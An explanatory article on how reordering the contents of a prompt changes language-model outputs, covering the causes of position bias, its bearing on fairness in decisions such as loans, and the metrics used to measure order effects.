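# Prompt Order Sensitivity in Language Models and Its Bearing on Fairness

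## What is reordered, and what fairness means here

Prompt order sensitivity is a language model's tendency to give a different output when someone rearranges the contents of its input, with nothing added, removed or reworded. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) calls it order dependency. Researchers know it best from multiple-choice questions, where shuffling the options can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it can occur on any task. It matters for fairness when the input describes people and the output helps decide who gets a loan or a job.

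Suppose a bank has money for one more loan and gives a language model this text:

> Applicant: Ana (nurse, Brazilian, aged 34). Ana earns €3,000 a month. Ana missed one card payment last year.
>
> Applicant: Tom (electrician, Irish, aged 51). Tom earns €3,100 a month. Tom has no savings.
>
> Which applicant should get the loan?

The bank could have arranged the same material differently at three levels.

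| What moves | One order | Another order |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses or statements | Ana earns €3,000 a month. Ana missed one card payment last year. | Ana missed one card payment last year. Ana earns €3,000 a month. |
| Attributes of one person | Ana (nurse, Brazilian, aged 34) | Ana (aged 34, Brazilian, nurse) |
| People being compared | Ana's description, then Tom's | Tom's description, then Ana's |

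The two versions in each row contain the same facts, and a loan officer would have no obvious reason to decide them differently. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists inputs whose order a designer would not want to matter: facts in a long text, the premises of a deduction, worked examples, answer options, and candidate solutions. Facts and premises correspond to the statements about Ana, while answer options and candidate solutions correspond to Ana and Tom.

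That list omits the attributes of a single person. Reddy, Srinivasan and Kanewala (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models*, test the order of these attributes with pairs of sentences. In one pair, "John, a 30-year-old African American software engineer" becomes "John, an African American software engineer, 30 years old". Reordering attributes in prose usually changes the wording too, as "30-year-old" becomes "30 years old" here. A bracketed list like Ana's, or a form with fields, avoids this problem. Another of their tests substitutes a female loan applicant for a male one to check for ordinary demographic bias. An order effect can appear even when no attribute changes.

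### Prompts, probabilities and randomness

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model to get it to do something. The model processes it as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with a probability of 0.33. The software draws one token from this distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

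A decision can depend on which of two of these probabilities is higher. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence by checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the likelier next token. In the loan example, the tokens would be "Ana" and "Tom", with probabilities of, say, 0.6 and 0.4. Reordering the prompt might shift them to 0.55 and 0.45, which leaves Ana the likelier answer, or to 0.45 and 0.55, which makes Tom likelier. Someone who looks only at the likelier answer will miss the first shift.

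Sampling can also make two orders of a prompt produce different answers by chance alone. If the model gives Tom a probability of 0.4 and the other answer 0.6, it will name Tom in about four runs out of ten even if the prompt doesn't change. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over output texts, with each call returning one sample from that distribution.

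A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. It raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 0.5, Ana's 0.6 becomes 0.69, and at τ = 2 it becomes 0.55. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows the same effect at these two settings on a small Mistral model and advises reporting the value used. Testers can no longer always choose the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a documentation page for a web framework, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject the setting with an error, while Gemini ignores it without one. On such models a tester has to run each prompt many times instead.

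Removing the randomness would not remove the order effect. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined language models as judges of other models' answers. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when the same prompt was run again (0.992, the highest figure in the study). It was also among the most position-biased, scoring 0.192 against the study's threshold of 0.10. Its verdicts were stable partly because it kept choosing the same position.

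### Invariance and equivariance

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, define the property in symbols. Take items $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ and a question $Q$. A permutation $\pi$ rearranges the numbers 1 to $n$, so that $\pi(1)$ is the number of the item that now stands first. Write $q_\pi$ for the prompt that lists the items in that order, from $T_{\pi(1)}$ to $T_{\pi(n)}$, and ends with the question. With three items and $\pi(1)=3$, $\pi(2)=1$, $\pi(3)=2$, the prompt runs $T_3, T_1, T_2, Q$. Three items have six possible orders and ten have 3,628,800. A model is permutation invariant if, for any two orders $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any output $y$,

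$$P(y \mid q_\pi) = P(y \mid q_{\pi'}).$$

The items can be statements, attributes or whole descriptions of people. Each item moves as a unit, and the words inside it stay in order. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) shows why that matters with an example of two people with opposite tastes, one of whom prefers Paris and the other London. Swapping "great" and "awful" turns one description into the other, so a model that discards too much order cannot tell them apart. A designer wants a prompt that is partly a set, whose members can appear in any order, and partly ordinary text.

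When the output is a verdict on one applicant, it should be invariant to order. If the bank asks only whether to approve Ana, the probability of "approve" should be the same for every order of her statements and attributes. In a comparison, however, the output may refer to a position. Suppose the model answers "the first applicant" both when the prompt lists Ana before Tom and when it lists Tom before Ana. The same answer gives the loan to Ana in the first case and to Tom in the second. For Ana to get the loan in both cases, the model has to answer "the second applicant" when Tom is listed first.

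This property, in which the output moves along with the input, is equivariance. Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DeciForm*, write it as

$$p(P, \Pi C) = \Pi\, p(P, C),$$

where $P$ is the context, $C$ the list of candidates, $p$ the list of their probabilities and $\Pi$ the reordering. If the probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) with Ana first, they must be (0.3, 0.7) with Tom first. Ana has 0.7 both times.

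Judge models often break this rule. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave each of four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and counted how often the judge picked the same slot both times. When the judges had to choose a winner, this happened for between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). A test that compared only the letter of the answer would have scored all of these pairs as consistent.

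Papers differ in how they use "invariance" and "equivariance". *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses "invariance" for comparisons too, but applies it to the choice after translating the label, "A" or "B", back into the option it stood for. In *One Pass, Any Order*, a paper on recommendation lists, Bito, Ren and He (2026) use "equivariance" to mean that each candidate keeps the same score wherever it appears. Both papers set the same requirement. A test of it should look for equivariance if the output is recorded by position, or for an unchanged result if it is recorded by name.

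Equivariant scores do not guarantee an equivariant decision. If Ana and Tom tie for the top score at 0.5 and the software picks whichever of them it reads first, the order of the list determines who gets the loan. Tian and colleagues therefore break ties using the candidates' content, which is the same in every order.

### Individual and group fairness

Individual fairness requires that people who are alike for the purpose at hand be treated alike. The standard source is *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), whose formal condition is that two people's outcomes may differ no more than the people themselves do. This requires a measure of similarity suited to the task, such as creditworthiness for a loan. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding one is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and they want it to be public and open to dispute. *AI Fairness Beyond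 Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that the approach has the practical advantage of requiring no demographic groups or data. A narrower version compares a person with a hypothetical double who differs only in a sensitive attribute, for example Ana with an Irish Ana.

Group fairness is the requirement that outcomes or error rates be comparable across demographic groups. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main criteria. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of Brazilian as of Irish applicants. Equalised odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. Predictive parity requires that, among approved applicants, the same share repay in every group. All three are properties of many decisions, so they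 cannot be assessed from a single decision about Ana.

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives an example in which group fairness can hold while individual fairness fails. Six people apply for a loan. David, Eve and Frank share a protected attribute that should be irrelevant, and Alice, Bob and Carol lack it. Bob, Carol, Eve and Frank have the attribute that matters for eligibility. If the bank approves Alice, Bob, Eve and Frank, two out of three applicants succeed in each group, so group fairness holds. But Carol is rejected although she is as eligible as Bob, so individual fairness fails. Approving Bob, Carol, Eve and Frank satisfies both.

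That solution is possible only because each group contains two eligible people. Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that when eligibility is uneven across groups, equal approval rates can require a bank to treat similar people differently, which makes the two requirements incompatible. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, disagrees, arguing that the conflict comes from applying the measures bluntly and that the principles behind them are compatible. This disagreement is about how to handle differences between groups. Order effects are a simpler case than most because a place in a list is not a difference between people.

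### Two uses of the word "fairness"

The definitions so far concern the treatment of people, but much of the research on prompt order uses "fairness" in a narrower, technical sense. Chu and colleagues use "order fairness" to mean that a model treats documents or worked examples alike wherever they appear in the prompt, so that its performance doesn't depend on their order. They pursue this with a training method that rewards answers for being both correct and stable. Their tests cover question answering, mathematics and sentiment classification, and none involves applicants.

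Work on judge models uses the word "fairness" in much the same way. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that the GPT-4 of the time tended to favour the first of two responses and ChatGPT the second. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a "Preference Fairness" metric, which measures how far a judge favours certain positions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and treats this as a problem for "evaluation fairness". The unfairness in that case is to a language model whose response happened to come second. Computer science has long applied the word to things other than people. Dwork and colleagues noted in 2011 that in distributed computing a system can count as fair if a process that keeps trying to make progress eventually does.

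Neither kind of fairness implies the other. A model that marks Ana down for being Brazilian, by the same amount in every order, has perfect order fairness but still treats her badly. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a model that summarises medical papers for a doctor and gives a different summary when their order changes. The doctor has good reason to distrust the model, but it has not treated one person worse than another.

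Both meanings of fairness apply when the items in the list are people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, including Cynthia Dwork, who co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, point out that a model comparing candidates raises a concern of algorithmic fairness if it slightly favors the first one. The technical fault is the same as with the medical papers, but here it can put a job applicant at a disadvantage.

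## Why word order affects a language model's output

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute the probability of each possible next token. Order effects come partly from the design of the layers and partly from tendencies the model learns from its training text.

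Ana's attributes, "nurse, Brazilian, 34", illustrate the effect of the design. For simplicity, we treat each attribute as one token and ignore the commas.

### Attention on its own ignores order

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token $i$, the model computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them vectors of length $d$. It multiplies the query of one token by the key of another to get a score, which determines how much the first token draws on the second:

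$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ add up to one, and the output $o_i$ is a weighted average of the values.

Suppose a question follows the list, and the exponentiated scores for the question's last token are 2 for "nurse", 1 for "Brazilian" and 1 for "34", ignoring the question's own tokens. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Reversing the list doesn't change them, because the formula doesn't use position and a sum is the same in any order. The attributes' vectors also keep their values and only move to new places in the list. The other parts of a layer process each token separately, so the model gives the same answer for both orders, however many layers it has.

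Without positional encodings or a causal mask, a transformer treats its input as an unordered collection of words, so it can't tell "Ana sued Tom" from "Tom sued Ana". Designers therefore add information about order, usually by using both.

### Positional encodings

A positional encoding makes the model's calculation depend on each token's position. GPT-2 uses an absolute encoding, which adds a different vector to the token at each position. Llama and Gemma models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. A simpler method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty of $m(i-j)$ from the score, where $i-j$ is the distance and $m$ is a fixed slope.

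ALiBi is the easiest to work through by hand. With $m = 0.5$ and the question's token straight after the list, the weight on "nurse" falls from 0.5 to 0.31, while "Brazilian" goes from 0.25 to 0.26 and "34" from 0.25 to 0.43. When the list is reversed, "nurse" is the nearest attribute and has a weight of 0.67, while "34" has only 0.12. The question now draws mostly on Ana's job, even though the attributes are the same.

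### The causal mask

A causal mask allows each token to attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it from the text. The mask gives Ana's attributes different access to each other in the two orders:

| Token | Can attend to, in "nurse, Brazilian, 34" | Can attend to, in "34, Brazilian, nurse" |
|---|---|---|
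| nurse | nurse | 34, Brazilian, nurse |
| Brazilian | nurse, Brazilian | 34, Brazilian |
| 34 | nurse, Brazilian, 34 | 34 |

Later tokens can't change the vectors of earlier ones. The vector for "nurse" can therefore reflect Ana's nationality and age in the second order but not in the first, where the model encodes "nurse" before processing either attribute. The question comes after all three attributes in both orders and can attend to each of them, but the vectors it draws on differ.

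Either device alone is enough to cause order effects. Egressy and Stühmer showed this by fine-tuning the small model Gemma 2B on a science quiz with each device present or absent. They measured its average accuracy across different orders of the answer options and the share of questions it answered correctly in every order.

| Causal mask on the prompt | Positional encoding | Average accuracy | Right in every order |
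|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| Yes | No | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No | Yes | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| No | No | 32.1% | 32.1% |

The two figures are equal only when both devices are absent. That version is the least accurate, because it also loses the order of the words within each option.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested the mask on a larger scale. They gave 21 models reading-comprehension questions with the passage either before or after the question and its answer options. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last. Leaving the passage out gave almost the same accuracy as putting it last. When the passage comes last, the model encodes the options without information from the passage and has to match them to it in a single step when it answers.

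Two interventions support this explanation. When Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked the options from attending to it, accuracy fell to 42.5%. When they kept the passage last but replaced the options' vectors with those computed from the better order, accuracy rose by 6 points. Comparisons between types of model also support it. Dream, which can attend in both directions within a block of text, had almost no gap. FalconMamba, which has no attention but processes text strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. BERT-style models, which have no causal mask, had no gap, but this is weaker evidence because Ok and Lee liken these models' results to those of small models that answered almost at random.

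Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 11.8 points when it answered directly and 2.0 points when it reasoned step by step first. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so its tokens can attend to both the passage and the options. The size of these gaps doesn't apply to a list like Ana's, because her attributes are much more alike than a passage and a set of options, which have different roles. But the same restriction on what each token can attend to applies in both cases.

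### How position bias builds up over layers

The mask also gives some positions more influence than others. In an untrained model, each token spreads its attention roughly evenly over the tokens available to it. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) uses this to calculate how much each token contributes to the last one.

In "nurse, Brazilian, 34", the first layer leaves "nurse" as it is, makes "Brazilian" an even mix of the first two tokens, and makes "34" an even mix of all three. The second layer averages these mixtures. The share of "nurse" in the final vector is then

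$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{11}{18},$$

while "Brazilian" has 5/18 and "34" has 2/18. If the list is reversed, "34" has 11/18 and "nurse" has 2/18. A third layer raises the first token's share to 79%.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if a model's weights stay within bounds, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. Real models have dozens of layers and do not show this collapse. Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem.

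Their proof leaves out residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps its own information. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included these connections in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They found that the mask favours early tokens, while residual connections favour recent ones, as do positional encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens. The combined influence is often U-shaped, with the beginning and end of a prompt counting for more than the middle. Across 30 pairings of a model with a text collection, their predictions differed from the measured influence by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 when residual connections were left out.

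Chowdhury found the U-shape in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2, so it doesn't depend on training. In Qwen2, the shape was almost identical with RoPE switched off.

All of this concerns influence, meaning how much the output responds to a small change in a token's vector. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues show that influence affects whether answers are right or wrong. Their measurements come from prompts of 256 tokens or more, far longer than a list of attributes. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) examined much shorter text in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2. The preference for recent words grew steadily from layer to layer, while the preference for early ones was weak and faded. The theory gives good reason to expect an order effect in Ana's case, but the bank can't use it to predict whether that effect will favor her first or last attribute.

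### Habits learned from text

Training is a second source of position bias. News articles put the most important facts first, and a model trained on many such texts can learn to give more weight to beginnings. In an ordinary model, this effect is hard to separate from that of the mask.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, separated the effects of model design and training data by controlling the training data. They trained eight models of different designs as retrievers, which search for documents relevant to a query. Each model went through four separate training runs of about 41,000 examples. The relevant information was always at the beginning of the document in one run, in the middle in another and at the end in a third. The fourth run mixed the three positions evenly.

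All eight models learned to favour whichever position their training rewarded. Before this training, the four with a causal mask or similar left-to-right design favoured the end of a document, but training that rewarded the beginning reversed this. After that training, one of the models, ModernBERT-base, scored 43% lower at its worst position than at its best, compared with 9% lower after balanced training. Across all the tests designed to detect position bias, balanced data reduced the bias by 56% to 87%.

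Ordinary training data rarely spreads relevant content evenly through a document. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that in MS MARCO, a dataset often used to train retrievers, the relevant content is concentrated at the start of documents. The resulting preference for early text can persist even when the order is arbitrary. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), researchers shuffled the sentences of documents before the models processed them, and whichever sentence came first still received extra weight. The order of fields in an application form may be just as arbitrary.

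These results come from retrievers, which don't make loan decisions, so they show what training can do, but not how much it does in a chat model. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find a matching item in a list. Accuracy was U-shaped when the training data favoured the first and last positions, but not when the data was balanced. Chowdhury found a U-shape before training, but measured influence rather than accuracy. Both findings could hold, because a network may learn to compensate for uneven influence when doing so improves its accuracy on the training data.

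Ok and Lee considered whether habit could explain their results, since models may be more used to seeing the passage first. Instruction tuning exposes a model to many prompts in that format, but the gap was almost the same with it (14.1 points) as without it (14.7). Five worked examples in the less familiar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Comparing tuned and untuned models can't exclude habits from pretraining, which both share, but the experiment that blocked attention is strong evidence that the mask matters more than habit in this task.

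A bank couldn't measure a model's order bias once and then correct for it in every prompt, because the size of the bias depends on the prompt. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 with two documents that disagreed and found that its preference for the first varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and how closely the documents repeated each other. Chu and colleagues cite earlier research that found no single order works best for every model or task.

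### Stable answers without order-blind internals

A standard language model almost certainly represents any two orderings of a prompt differently. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a transformer with a causal mask is set up and trained by common methods, any two different prompts produce different final vectors with probability one. They also found no two prompts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from these vectors to the output probabilities.

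Such a model therefore cannot be exactly permutation invariant, except when rounding happens to make its outputs equal. The difference between outputs can still be too small to change which answer is more likely.

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, examined how internal differences relate to correct answers. Each problem is a shuffled list of rules, such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, followed by a question such as the value of G(F(3)). The model has to use F(3) = 7 and then G(7) = −2, and ignore the other rules. Tao tested 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 100 problems at each of three difficulty levels, presenting each problem in 50 orderings.

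For each prompt, Tao averaged the vectors of all its tokens at a given layer. Call this average $h_{t,p}$ for problem $t$ in ordering $p$. Let $\mu_p$ be the mean over all $T$ problems in that ordering, and $\mu$ the mean over all $P$ orderings. The signal-to-noise ratio, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \lVert \mu_p - \mu \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{PT}\sum_p \sum_t \lVert h_{t,p} - \mu_p \rVert^2}.$$

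The ratio's numerator measures how far apart the orderings are, and its denominator measures how much the problems differ within one ordering. A high ratio means that the model represents the orderings distinctly. Tao averaged the ratio over all layers to get one figure per model.

Tao found that more accurate models tended to represent the orderings more distinctly, even though the order has no bearing on the answer. The rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio was 0.86 for two-step problems with four irrelevant chains, 0.73 for two-step problems with seven, and 0.62 for three-step problems with four. Larger models tend to score higher on both measures, and adjusting for size lowered the correlations to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47, the last of which is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.078).

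Tao distinguishes answer invariance, where the answer stays the same across prompt orders, from representation invariance, where the internal vectors also stay the same. A model can have the first without the second. An auditor who finds that a model's internal vectors change with prompt order therefore hasn't shown that its decisions do, and needs to compare the decisions across orders.

The study is correlational, its problems are synthetic, and several of the models are variants of one another, so it doesn't show that representing order helps a model reason. The ratio may also reflect superficial traces of position, as Tao acknowledges. Accuracy in the study is an average over all orderings, so a model that scores 60% could be solving the same problems in every ordering or different ones in each.

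### Rounding

Even without positional encoding or a causal mask, a model's output can vary slightly with word order, because computers store numbers with limited precision and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Attention involves many such sums, and language models often use 16-bit numbers, which are far less precise.

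Egressy and Stühmer had proved that their model was invariant, but reordering the input still changed the sequence of low-level calculations, and the small discrepancies added up from layer to layer. They trained the model in 16-bit precision but ran every test in 32-bit, where they found no inconsistencies.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured how much order still affects Mitra, a model that makes predictions from tables and has no positional encoding for rows or columns. Reordering them changed its probabilities by at most 0.3% on average and left at least 99.5% of its predicted labels the same. Two similar models that do encode position shifted at least ten times as much when the columns were reordered, and all three models would fail a test that required identical probabilities.

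## How an order effect is measured

Almost no language model gives identical probabilities for every order, so researchers measure how much the output changes and how often the change is large enough to alter a decision. They also need to separate the effect of the order from the model's ordinary randomness, which some studies fail to do.

### The basic experiment

A tester keeps the content the same, writes it out in several orders, runs each version several times and compares the results. The tester can run all six orders of three statements, but has to choose a sample of the possible orders when there are ten.

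In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) drew six random orders for each question and tested all 18 models on the same six, so luck in the choice of orders couldn't favour one model over another. For their analysis of reordered images, they dropped questions that referred to an image's position, because reordering changes what such a question asks.

A random sample of orders may put one item first more often than the others. Rotation avoids this by putting each item in each position exactly once, as in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. This design is called counterbalanced, and it needs only *n* orders for *n* items. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests multiple-choice questions this way. But rotation barely changes which items are neighbours. B directly follows A in two of the three orders, and A never directly follows B, so rotation would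 miss an effect that depends on reading B just before A. Ok and colleagues therefore treat the flip rate from rotations as a lower bound on the rate over all orders.

### How much the output changes

Suppose the bank's model reads three statements about Ana: her earnings (E), her missed payment (M) and her six years at the same hospital (H). The probabilities below are invented.

| Order | Probability of "approve" | Likelier answer |
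|---|---|---|
| E, M, H | 0.62 | approve |
| E, H, M | 0.58 | approve |
| M, E, H | 0.46 | reject |
| M, H, E | 0.55 | approve |
| H, E, M | 0.60 | approve |
| H, M, E | 0.41 | reject |

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes when the order changes. For Ana, the result depends on which two orders the tester compares: 8 of the 15 possible pairs give different answers and 7 give the same one. Paruchuri and colleagues avoid choosing a pair by counting a flip whenever the answers are not all the same:

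$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{i,1}, \ldots, y_{i,K} \text{ are not all equal}\,\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of cases, $K$ the number of orders and $y_{i,k}$ the answer to case $i$ in order $k$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ana counts as a flip. Even the steadiest of the 18 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped in 13.4% of cases on average.

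This flip rate can only rise as a tester adds orders. Testing three orders revealed most, but not all, of the flips found with six, so flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of orders. The length of the list also affects the rate. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared an original order with one shuffled order and found that the flip rate on one dataset rose from 4.7% with two options to 17.0% with twenty.

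The Consistency Rate, which Chu and colleagues introduced, is the share of orders that give the commonest answer, averaged over cases:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{y} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{i,k} = y\,].$$

In Ana's case, 4 of the 6 orderings give the most common answer, a share of 0.67. Unlike the flip rate, this share distinguishes a case with one different answer from one that splits evenly. With only two possible answers it can't fall below 0.5, so 0.67 is closer to the minimum than it looks.

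The worst-case gap is the difference between the best and the worst order. For Ana it is 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21, the most that the order of her statements can add to her chance of a loan. For questions with known answers, the gap can be a difference in accuracy instead. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests of two Gemini models, accuracy averaged 0.629 in a single run. Always choosing the worst order would have lowered it to 0.580, and always choosing the best would have raised it to 0.674.

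Total variation distance also captures changes that don't alter the most likely answer, such as the fall in Ana's probability from 0.62 to 0.58. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, which for a yes/no decision is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) applied it to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On a question-classification task, the average distance was 0.168 between two orders and 0.042 between two identical requests.

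### Which position gains

A flip rate doesn't show whether the changed answers favour a particular position. Ok and colleagues measure this separately. Let $f$ be the shares of all answers that fall on each position, let $g$ be the same shares among the flipping cases only, and let FL be the flip rate. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

$$\operatorname{std}(f) = \mathrm{FL} \times \operatorname{std}(g),$$

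where std is the standard deviation across positions. A case whose answer never changes lands once on every position as the options rotate, so only the flipping cases can make the shares uneven. Ok and colleagues call $\operatorname{std}(g)$ the positional skew.

Suppose two models each compare 100 pairs of applicants in both orders. Model A's choice depends on the order for 40 pairs, and it picks whoever comes first in 30 of them and whoever comes second in 10. Model B's choice depends on the order for 20 pairs, and it always picks whoever comes first in those. Both models choose the first applicant 60% of the time and score 0.1 on the combined measure (0.4 × 0.25 for Model A and 0.2 × 0.5 for Model B), even though the order affects twice as many of Model A's choices. If Model A's 40 pairs had split evenly between first and second place, its combined measure would have been zero.

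*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tested a Llama model with and without reasoning. Reasoning barely changed the model's flip rate (54.7% without, 53.3% with), but the spread of its accuracy across the positions of the right answer fell from 5.56 to 0.81. A tester who looked only at the spread would have concluded that reasoning had nearly eliminated the order effect.

### What accuracy hides

Comparing accuracy in one order with accuracy in another, which is possible when each case has a right answer, can miss much of an order effect. Jiang and Zhai (2026) show this in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They told models who was standing in front of whom and asked whether one named person was in front of another. Each of 1,800 problems came in two versions with the same answer. The second version reshuffled the statements and reworded some, so that "Amy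 is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy".

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 70.0% of the first versions and 72.0% of the second versions correctly, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Yet 278 answers went from right to wrong, and 314 went from wrong to right. These changes affected almost a third of the problems but nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

Jiang and Zhai therefore sort each pair of answers into one of three groups. $R$ is the share of pairs with both answers right, $D$ the share with both wrong, and $U$ the share with exactly one right, so that

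$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}.$$

For GPT-5-mini, $R$ was 54.6%, $D$ 12.6% and $U$ 32.9%. The two accuracies alone don't determine this split. If the accuracies are $A_1$ and $A_2$, $R$ can be anything from $A_1 + A_2 - 1$ (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of the two. With accuracies of 70% and 72%, $R$ can be anything from 42% to 70%. At the lower end, 58% of the pairs would have changed, and at the upper end, 2%.

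Stability alone can be just as misleading, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every order. Chu and colleagues measure this with the Overconfidence Rate, which is the largest share of orders that give the same wrong answer, averaged over cases. When they trained the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on reordered copies of mathematics problems, it became more consistent partly by repeating the same mistakes. Its Consistency Rate was 83.2%, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training, but its accuracy was 18.8% instead of 28.3%, and its Overconfidence Rate was 64.9% instead of 51.2%.

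A model that approves everyone is also perfectly stable. Jiang and Zhai allow for this by comparing the observed agreement, $R + D$, with the agreement that would arise if the model gave its yes and no answers at random in their usual proportions. If $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, this chance agreement is $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the corrected score is

$$\kappa = \frac{(R + D) - [q^2 + (1-q)^2]}{1 - [q^2 + (1-q)^2]}.$$

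If a bank's model approves 90% of applications under each of two prompt orders, its decisions will match 82% of the time on average by chance alone. An observed match rate of 85% then gives a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect.

$R$ and $D$ require a right answer, which may not exist for Ana's loan when the bank decides. The flip rate and Consistency Rate don't need one, because they rely only on the rule that the answer should stay the same when the order changes. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

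### The noise baseline

Even GPT-5-mini's 592 changed answers don't all reflect the new presentation, because the model samples its answers. Suppose a model approves Ana with probability $p$ in every order. Two runs disagree if the first approves her and the second rejects her, which has probability $p(1-p)$, or if the reverse happens, which has the same probability. Together,

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2p(1-p).$$

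At $p = 0.7$ this is 42%, even with no order effect. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves the same formula for models that grade many items in one prompt, with the random arrangement of the items in place of the sampling.

The problem grows with more runs. The chance that six runs all agree at $p = 0.7$ is $0.7^6 + 0.3^6$, or 12%, so a tester who counts any disagreement among six answers as a flip would record one 88% of the time. Testers can correct for this with a noise baseline, the flip rate when the identical prompt is run the same number of times.

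Jiang and Zhai sent GPT-5-mini its original prompts a second time, and 24.9% of the answers changed. The 32.9% change rate is therefore only 8 percentage points above the baseline, and part of that difference comes from the rewording. A baseline is still needed when the temperature is set to zero. In Paruchuri and colleagues' tests at that setting, Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 21% of medical questions across six orders of the evidence, and on 15% across six runs of a single order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 20% and 11%.

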